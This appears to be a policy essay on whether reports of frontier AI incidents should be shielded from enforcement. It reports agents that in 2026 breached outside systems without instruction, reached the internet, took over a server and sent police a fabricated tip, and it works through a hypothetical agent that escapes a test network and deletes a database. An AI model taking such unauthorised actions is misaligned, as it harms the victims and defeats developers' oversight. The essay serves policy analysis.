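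New York guarded against part of this problem by requiring developers that follow a designated federal law to send it a copy of each report when they file it federally. New York could presumably use its copy as it likes, unless the federal law protected the report wherever it went, as the 2022 cyber law does. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits as strict as those Illinois requires. The same federal law would therefore reduce enforcement power by different amounts in the three states.

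### The case for leaving reports usable

Reporting systems that limit punishment mostly do not protect reports of the worst events. The American and Danish schemes for pilots, for example, exclude accidents. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are closer to an accident than to a near miss, because somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has begun. Few people would want a developer to escape a fine for a death because it was the first to report it, particularly when victims and the police would often know anyway.

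Deception by a model is a harder case because often only the developer will know about it. That makes protection more useful for encouraging reports, but it also makes each report more valuable as evidence. California lets each large developer write its own safety rules, and the only penalty in SB 53 for ignoring them is a fine sought by the attorney general. If he could not use a report that revealed a breach, he would have to prove the breach from records held mostly by the developer, and he might not know which ones to ask for.

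The legislature also wanted the reports for both purposes. It found that incident reporting lets the government monitor and respond to new dangers, and that greater transparency can advance accountability. The law's text does not discuss whether the second purpose might undermine the first.

The penalties may be too small to worry developers much. For the smallest of the large developers, with revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is slightly less than a day's revenue. Immunity from such a fine would probably not change many decisions. A developer is more likely to worry about customers, investors and lawsuits, and a bar on state enforcement would not help with any of those. The lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed kept incident reports from being written mainly because they feared plaintiffs.

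Supporters of protection can answer that because the American form is short, the harm will fall on the internal analysis behind it. Before a developer writes three sentences for California, its engineers have to work out what the model did, and a lawyer who expects a lawsuit may ask them to do it by telephone so that there is no written record. The states could reduce this harm by protecting the analysis and leaving the report open to use, much as American medicine protects a hospital's analysis but not the patient's chart. None of the three state laws does this.

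If reports can be used in enforcement, developers may also write vaguer frameworks. A developer that promises human approval of every change a model makes to monitoring software can be fined for one unapproved change. If it promises only "appropriate oversight" of such changes, the attorney general will struggle to prove a breach, however candid the report. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects, and lets its new office make rules. If those rules require specific commitments, New York's attorney general will be able to compare reports with them.

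## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and what followed disclosure

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other companies' systems, got into non-public files on a government health portal and sent the police a false tip about a murder, all without being asked to. State laws on frontier AI probably required few of the resulting disclosures, since nobody is known to have died and no known damage came near $1 billion. Regulators and plaintiffs were also free to use any account of an incident that a developer published. If fear of sanctions silences companies, these developers should have said very little, but they disclosed a good deal, though often late.

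### From event to disclosure

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in one of its cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

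In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI described earlier warnings that it had missed. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI repaired what it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

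In June an OpenAI agent had also got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face incident. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitting that the company "should have been a lot faster".

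Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported that a search of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which a model got into an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Another case came to light in August, while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic disclosed it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

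Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers events that the company considers much less serious. Two of them received most of the public attention. A Claude model that was supposed to practise filling in a government form submitted real ones. The State Department counted 20 visa applications and processed none of them. Another model invented a witness account of an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it.

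The dates in the table are in 2026 unless it gives another year.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told the victim | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | Public by 13 October |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | Anthropic on 30 July |
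| Anthropic: fourth organisation | January | August | By 9 September | Anthropic on 9 September |
| Anthropic: visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | Probably in a review that began in July | 8 October | Anthropic on 9 October, without naming the department |
| Anthropic: police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | The police and Anthropic on 9 October |

The dates for the visa forms come from a State Department official quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). The dates for the tip come from the police, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*. The police statement described Anthropic's report as still to come, so the police may have spoken a few hours before Anthropic did.

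Less is public about the other two developers. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the company Mitiga, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. The article also lists Meta among the developers that disclosed unauthorised actions.

### Inquiries and demands

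The broadest official inquiry is the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC). On 30 September an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported. According to Axios, the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure did not prompt it, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about.

In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. By then the attack had been public for more than seven weeks. Keeping quiet would have spared OpenAI the inquiry only if Hugging Face had never worked out whose agents were responsible.

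Candour did expose Anthropic to criticism from Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives. Casar wrote to the company on 10 August with questions about the July disclosures, and Anthropic answered two weeks later. In his reply, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and had not said how often in the past year a model had acted outside its authorised container. He called what it did disclose "troubling on its own terms" and noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for three months. He also quoted OpenAI's admission about late May to press Anthropic on whether anyone there had seen similar signs before 23 July.

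Foreign governments mostly objected to the delays. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern". On 13 October K. Shanmugam, a senior minister in Singapore, said his country and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately. Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert Singapore as soon as it was "confident" that something had happened, but gave no deadline. He said some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to know at once, and that OpenAI would support legislation to settle the matter.

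On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm, and that this process was "not optional". PJ Media points out that the force named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents. The force's members include an official responsible for consumer protection, so developers that report to the force may be informing someone with the power to penalise them.

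A few days later the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies then issued voluntary guidance on handling such incidents.

### Would the victim have found out anyway?

In the earlier model of self-reporting, a company has more reason to come forward when someone else is likely to expose it. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face is therefore weak evidence of candour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and called in law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI had little reason to expect to stay anonymous for long.

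Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence, because the victims Anthropic notified did not know anything had happened. It told them three days after finding the incidents and the public three days after that. This is hard to reconcile with the view that companies without immunity will keep quiet.

Still, Anthropic's chance of keeping the matter secret was not very good either. Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, was helping with the review. After OpenAI's announcement, journalists and politicians were bound to ask every other developer whether the same thing had happened to them. Anthropic could also expect some credit for disclosing the incidents, and its report listed several ways in which they were less alarming than OpenAI's. Fear for its reputation and pride in it would both have led the company to publish, so the dates are not evidence for one motive over the other.

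Anthropic made its October disclosures after the FTC had confirmed its investigation, so the open inquiry did not stop the company from publishing more. However, a company that expects investigators to demand its records has less to gain from hiding them.

A developer that tells a public body about an incident should expect the public to hear of it. Anthropic's report named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request, but the State Department confirmed the visa applications and the police issued a statement. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic notified the police two days before it published its report, and the State Department one day before. It may have held back both notices until the report was nearly ready, or it may have spent the time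 checking what had happened.

### Slow to find or slow to tell

If developers were hiding incidents because they feared liability, most of the delay should come between finding an incident and telling the victim, rather than before the incident is found. At Anthropic, most of the delay came before. The police heard about the false tip 81 days after the model sent it and nine days after Anthropic found out. The earliest of the three July incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and the victims heard within three days of discovery.

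The Medicare breach fits less well. TechRadar's article puts the total delay at 84 days. OpenAI found the breach in August and gave notice on 10 September, so between 10 and 40 of those days came after discovery. Lehane said that OpenAI's review involved 50 petabytes of data, which better explains the delay in finding the breach than the delay in emailing notice of it. Liability or arguments about how certain to be before giving notice may have contributed, but nothing the company has published shows which.

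The companies supplied all these discovery dates, and a discovery can't always be tied to a single date. OpenAI says it detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, but its staff had been looking at related behaviour since May.

Fear of penalties can slow detection. Arlen and Kraakman argued that a firm may prefer not to look for offences it would be penalised for. Anthropic's behaviour does not fit this very well. It kept records that could embarrass it, and later widened its search from 141,006 runs to about 481 million transcripts. But it began looking only when a competitor's failure was in the news, and by then the records of the January breach had gone unread for six months. Neither the threat of a fine nor an offer of leniency seems to have prompted the search.

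*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that warnings in large organisations often fail to reach the people who could act on them, even when everybody means well. This explanation does not involve fear. The alert of 27 June fits it closely. A tool detected the problem, staff investigated and wrote down what they found, and the evaluation kept running. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Much the same happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where workers photographed the rust and nobody worked out what it meant.

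Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting modelled on NASA's system for pilots. That might have helped an engineer who disagreed with the June decision take her concern outside the company, but it would not have helped the staff on call, who had reported the problem and, as far as anyone knows, were not afraid to. OpenAI's own remedy is a set of rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who then has the authority to stop a run.

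### What a company will put in writing

OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and had technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, assist them. Schwarcz and colleagues found that this arrangement often produces no written report. OpenAI nevertheless published 37 pages, including information that would be very useful to a plaintiff about the decision in June to let the evaluation continue.

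OpenAI took five weeks, and some pressure, to publish a detailed report. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July executives at other AI companies were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's account with the attacker's. As the injured party, Hugging Face had much less to fear from publishing, so the contrast is what we would expect if liability makes companies say less. But OpenAI also had more to investigate, and its later report was much more detailed than its first account.

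METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period covers the attack but not the sighting in May or the decision in June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how staff handled the early warnings. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic would probably not have found the January breach in August if it had not been collecting transcripts for METR.

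### Incidents that outsiders cannot see

The incidents above were all disclosed, so a developer that said nothing out of fear would not appear in the table. Mitiga's co-founder counts about 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, but estimates from developers' reports and other documented cases that the true number is over 80. He doesn't explain how he counted, and a single report can describe one action or a whole category of them.

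Anthropic's second search is the closest thing to an audit. It found the same four breaches and no others as serious, which suggests that the company has not missed many in the records it searched. But Anthropic ran the search itself and used Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage, so both searches could have missed the same kinds of events. The company has also withheld at least one incident on purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted the incident from a risk report, even though its own model's review had found that some version of the text could be published.

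Outsiders found a few cases. Transluce, an independent AI research lab, spotted a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that were probably OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during its tests.

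The institute also published its total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the count as 9 out of 43 runs, or about one in five. Anthropic's July search had found 6 out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's runs probably never came near a real target. The two rates are therefore very weak evidence of which tester was more careful, and the counts alone, 9 and 6, would be even less useful to a regulator.

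Outsiders also cannot tell whether a developer reported any of these incidents to California under SB 53, though most of them would fall outside the law's four categories. The most likely exception is a case where a model deceived its developer. The state's anonymised summary may not show whether a company reported either, because there are so few large developers that the state will have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

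## Proposals for a protected AI safety channel and their cost to enforcement

Most of the 2026 incidents probably fell outside the state reporting laws. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is far from clear that any of the three laws required a report even for the Hugging Face breach. A developer that reported voluntarily would have had no promise about how officials could use what it disclosed. Several groups have proposed channels for voluntary reports, often modeled on NASA's system for pilots, but most of the proposals leave out the legal protection that pilots get.

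### The designs on offer

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim found that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the two aims tend to require opposite design choices. They suggest that policymakers may need several systems, each with one aim. For example, developers could send voluntary reports to a body that cannot punish them, and citizens could complain to a regulator that can order audits.

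In these industries, regulators usually run the compulsory systems. A less obvious reason for someone else to run the voluntary ones, according to Wei and Heim, is that a regulator may not want reports that make it look bad. The FAA inspector who left Southwest's aircraft flying had a similar worry.

European aviation law makes reporting compulsory and also restricts punishment, a combination that designers may seldom use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, cites this law as evidence that the two are compatible and suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the EU AI Act. That article covers only high-risk systems, so extending the approach to the general-purpose models behind the 2026 incidents would require a parallel change to Article 55.

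*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to government and share some of the information with each other and with independent experts. Only the government would learn how a model was trained. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, and they might pay a deposit that they recovered by taking part in good faith. If a law backed the scheme, it would include a safe harbour from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". This wording could protect developers only from being sued for filing a report, or it could also stop anyone, including victims, from suing over the incident itself.

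The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in August 2026. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would report certain near misses and any case in which an AI system entered someone else's system without permission. They would have four business days to send a confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary facts where appropriate, and 90 days to give an update on repairs. An operator would still have to report an incident if it had mistakenly believed that the target was simulated.

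Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) notes that SAFE has no safe harbour. The newsletter TinyFish quotes the draft as preserving the legal rights of "regulators and affected parties", so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs that members must keep under SAFE. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but this is weak evidence of support because nobody has had to report anything yet. The named drafters are also mostly companies that sell security or infrastructure and would gain from reading other companies' reports.

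The federal guidance of 16 October, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits. A near miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. According to National Law Review, developers should first meet their legal duties and then voluntarily share both incidents and near misses with specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The definition excludes agents tricked by attackers, because the agencies treat them as instructed. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga also objects that the guidance is written for organisations that train or test agents, although none of the victims of the 2026 incidents was doing so at the time.

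NIST does not regulate AI developers, so it could collect their safety reports as NASA collects pilots' reports. But voluntary guidance cannot stop a court from demanding a report or stop NIST from passing it to the FTC. The guidance also does not address privilege. National Law Review therefore advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Schwarcz and colleagues found that this arrangement had kept many reports from being written. NIST plans to examine what AI-specific reporting requires, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so it may yet address the problem.

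Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their March 2025 agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* credits the first year with concrete improvements but describes none of them, and the Future of Life Institute said the details of how the agreement is used were unclear. The Forum argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. This is plausible, though the Forum's members have an interest in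 avoiding such a duty.

On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot in which countries would agree on categories of incident and what to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. He also wants contributions from governments and businesses that use the models, because they see near misses that no law requires anyone to report. The proposal, as described in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, included no legal protection. Reporting to India's planned national incident database, by contrast, would carry no threat of penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

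| Proposal | Who would hold the reports | What it protects | What it leaves out | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Separate bodies for learning and for accountability | Reporters to the learning body, from punishment | Attacks on AI systems | None |
| Kolt and colleagues | Government, with parts shared | Developers, from liability for taking part | Careless or deliberate misreporting | None, but they want one |
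| SAFE | A neutral body that does not exist yet | Confidentiality | Regulators' and victims' legal rights | None |
| October guidance | NIST and the NSA | Nothing specific | Agents that attackers have tricked | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members | Limits on members' use of the information | Anything outside three categories | A private agreement |
| Singapore's pilot | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | None |

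### One incident under four rules

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a network that is meant to be sealed. The agent gets out through a gap, finds a leaked password and enters the servers of a company that books appointments for clinics. It copies 40,000 patients' details and deletes a database, and the booking company loses $3 million. A month earlier, an engineer had described the gap in a ticket in the team's ordinary fault tracker, and a manager had postponed the repair to meet a release date. The developer had promised in its published framework to close such gaps within a week.

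After the incident, staff write the regulator a short report that mentions the ticket. They also write a longer analysis, which shows that agents had used the same gap three times before without causing harm.

A legislature could treat a developer's report in four ways. With no protection, anyone may use it. With a reduced penalty, anyone may still use it, but the regulator lowers the fine, for example from $1 million to $250,000, because the developer reported on time. With use immunity, modelled on the 2022 cyber law, nobody may use the report against the developer or request it under public-records law, but the ticket and the logs remain usable. With full privilege, the report and the analysis go to an independent body, as a hospital's analysis of an error does, and nobody else can obtain them.

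| | No protection | Reduced penalty | Use immunity | Full privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Proves the broken promise from the report | Proves it the same way, for a smaller fine | Knows about the ticket but must obtain it separately | Must discover the ticket unaided |
| Booking company | Can use the report, ticket and analysis | Can use the same documents | Can use the ticket, and the analysis unless staff wrote it only for the report | Can use the ticket if its lawyer asks for the right records |
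| Public | Can read the report | Can read the report | Gets anonymised summaries at most | Gets anonymised lessons at most |

California's present law matches the first column, with a public-records exemption added. The ticket is equally good evidence in all four columns, and the rules differ mainly in who learns that it exists. The booking company has its own server logs and $3 million at stake, so its lawyer will demand every record about the gap and will probably find the ticket even under full privilege. If the agent had entered the servers and left without touching anything, nobody would be demanding those records.

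Illinois's SB 3444 would have shielded developers that published safety reports from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The booking company lost only $3 million, so it would have kept its claim. If the agent had instead disabled hospital equipment and 100 patients had died, their families might have lost theirs. A published safety report describes a company's general practices and would probably not mention this gap, so the public would have received little in exchange for the shield. Use immunity hides the report but leaves every claim intact, which is much better for the victims of a disaster.

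How much a protected channel weakens enforcement depends on how many more incidents developers report under each rule. Nobody knows this for AI, so the figures below are invented to illustrate the effect. The example assumes 100 incidents, of which the regulator can find 10 per cent by itself. It also assumes that if the regulator may use reports as leads (derivative use), it can prove half the reported cases from other records.

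| Rule | Incidents reported | Incidents the regulator knows about | Incidents it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30 | 37 | 37 |
| Reduced penalty | 50 | 55 | 55, of which 50 at a quarter of the fine |
| Use immunity, derivative use allowed | 70 | 73 | 38 |
| Use immunity, derivative use barred | 80 | 82 | 10 |
| Full privilege | 80, to the independent body | 10 | 10 |

On these assumptions, use immunity with derivative use allowed does not reduce the number of cases punished, and the regulator learns of twice as many incidents. The regulator punishes the most cases under the reduced penalty, but total fines fall from $37 million to $17.5 million. These results depend on the reporting figures in the first column. If protection raised reporting only from 30 to 40, the regulator could punish 26 cases under use immunity with derivative use allowed, 11 fewer than with no protection.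 The breach lawyers interviewed by Schwarcz and colleagues feared plaintiffs much more than regulators, so a promise that binds only the regulator could easily have such a small effect.

### Following up a protected report

If officials may follow up what they read, the regulator in the example will ask for the ticket, and the immunity will protect the developer from little more than having its own words quoted. If officials may not follow up, the regulator has to show that it would have found the ticket anyway.

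The Oliver North case shows how hard it can be to keep protected testimony from influencing a prosecution. In 1987 Congress gave North, a former White House aide, immunity for his televised testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors sealed the evidence they already had, and in 1989 a jury convicted him on three counts. An appeal court set the convictions aside the next year because no one had made sure that his testimony had not influenced the witnesses, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case.

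A regulator of frontier AI would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It would employ few people who understand how agents escape from test networks, and it would want them both to read reports and to advise on enforcement. It could split them into two teams and record what each had seen, but it might not have enough specialists to do so.

*One report, many missions*, an SC Media opinion article about the cyber law, argues that a report should keep its protection when it passes from CISA to any other federal agency. Each agency could still ask the company for more information when its own work required it. If agencies may use the answers in enforcement, the proposal would in effect allow derivative use, which is far easier to administer than a ban on it.

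Developers can also respond by changing where they record known faults. After one lawsuit over a ticket, a lawyer might tell engineers to record them only in the protected system, much as a hospital can keep its incident forms short. A law could prevent this by protecting only accounts written after an event and leaving tickets, logs and change records unprotected wherever the company stores them. It would also have to require companies to keep those records. The October guidance recommends tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and the preservation of blocked actions, but it is voluntary.

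Southwest's record suggests two more conditions. A report should receive no protection if the regulator was already investigating the event, and a developer should not be able to combine repeated events in one report.

### What it would take to find incidents without reports

Protecting reports weakens enforcement less if the regulator can find incidents by itself. In the invented figures, a regulator that found 40 of 100 incidents by itself could punish all 40 under full privilege, more than the 37 that the weaker regulator punishes with no protection.

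The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors built from scratch. If the government stationed two inspectors at each developer, as the NRC does at each nuclear plant, it would need only ten people. But ten people could not read all the records, and Anthropic's July search found only about one bad run in 23,500. An inspector who read 10,000 records at random would have about a two in three chance of seeing no bad runs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, she would need to read about 70,000, which would take more than six years at ten minutes each.

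So inspectors would have to write their own automated searches, run them on the developer's systems and be sure that the logs were complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, the highest of which would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now any regulator will depend partly on what developers choose to tell it, however many inspectors it hires.

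### The case for protecting nothing

American companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, so a state can require reports and punish silence without offering anything in return. Frontier developers are rich companies with good lawyers, unlike a nurse who fears for her job. OpenAI and Anthropic published damaging accounts in 2026 without immunity. The fines that immunity would waive are small compared with developers' revenue, while victims' losses may be large.

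Other safety duties may also depend on liability to be effective. The Institute for Security and Technology assessed a proposed framework under which federal evaluators must test models before release but cannot block them, and a developer may release a model if the evaluators miss a deadline. The Institute argued that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, has to be the backstop. If a law removed that liability, a developer that ignored the evaluators' findings would have little to lose.

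The reply is that a state can enforce a duty only if it has some chance of noticing a breach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no instrument that imposed a binding duty to report near misses. A legislature could write one, but if a developer logged 40 blocked actions and called them all routine, the state would rarely know. The disclosures of 2026 are little help here because they don't show what companies do when nobody else is asking. The backstop argument also counts against shielding developers from liability for harm, but it has much less force against protecting reports of events that harmed nobody.

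A weakness of this reply is that nobody has shown that immunity would produce more reports from AI developers. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), there is little work on how to support voluntary reporting of AI incidents. SAFE could provide some evidence if it goes ahead. The case for immunity will look much weaker if frontier developers join and report their near misses without a safe harbour, and stronger if the reports come mostly from cloud and security companies.

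### Which rule for which data

Near misses are the best candidates for immunity. A single harmless event is of little use to a prosecutor, but it may help engineers at another company fix the same weakness. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near misses. The EU's Code of Practice currently offers only a narrow route. A developer asks whether a near miss has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe enough. If so, it updates its safety framework or model report, so the Commission may see the developer's conclusion without learning what happened.

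However, three harmless escapes through one gap are strong evidence that somebody should have closed it. A legislature could therefore protect the report for a fixed period, perhaps the 60 days that the EPA normally allowed for correcting a violation, and let the regulator use it if the gap was still open afterwards. Reporting a fault would then put the developer at risk only if it failed to fix the fault in time.

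Anonymity will help less in AI than in aviation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative with fixed categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. Because there are so few frontier developers, the categories might have to be as broad as "network fault", which would be too broad for an engineer to know what to fix.

Whether to protect internal evaluation results is a harder question. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously, an argument Arlen made earlier about monitoring. But the results are also the best evidence of whether a developer's public safety claims are true. It would be wrong to treat a bad result as a violation in itself, since the tests are meant to find dangerous behaviour.

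A more workable rule would let the regulator see all results but use them only to judge what the developer did next, such as releasing the model anyway. Full privilege would be the worst choice here, because it would hide the evidence that a published claim was false.

Outside testers need a separate protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith auditors and safety researchers, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection leaves no gap in liability. Auditors would give their full findings to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary. The developer would remain answerable for any faults found.

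A developer that reports harm that has already happened should get a reduced penalty at most. The booking company and its patients did not agree to a bargain between the developer and the state, and the developer is less likely to keep the harm secret when the company has its own logs. A smaller fine for prompt reporting gives the developer a reason to warn them quickly without affecting their legal claims. If the legislature also wants a candid analysis afterwards, it can protect that document alone, as long as the victims get a full factual record.

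Any rule that protects reports should exclude false statements, like those FirstEnergy made about Davis-Besse. The exclusion has to be explicit, because use immunity would otherwise bar a regulator from using a false report to prove that it was false.

Kolt and colleagues would punish negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, which may be too strict for early reports. A developer with 72 hours to file will get some things wrong, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* suggests that details that are hard to assess at that stage, such as the number of people harmed, be optional or left for a later submission. Punishing only knowing or reckless falsehoods, and letting developers correct other errors without penalty, would give them less reason to file a report with almost no information.
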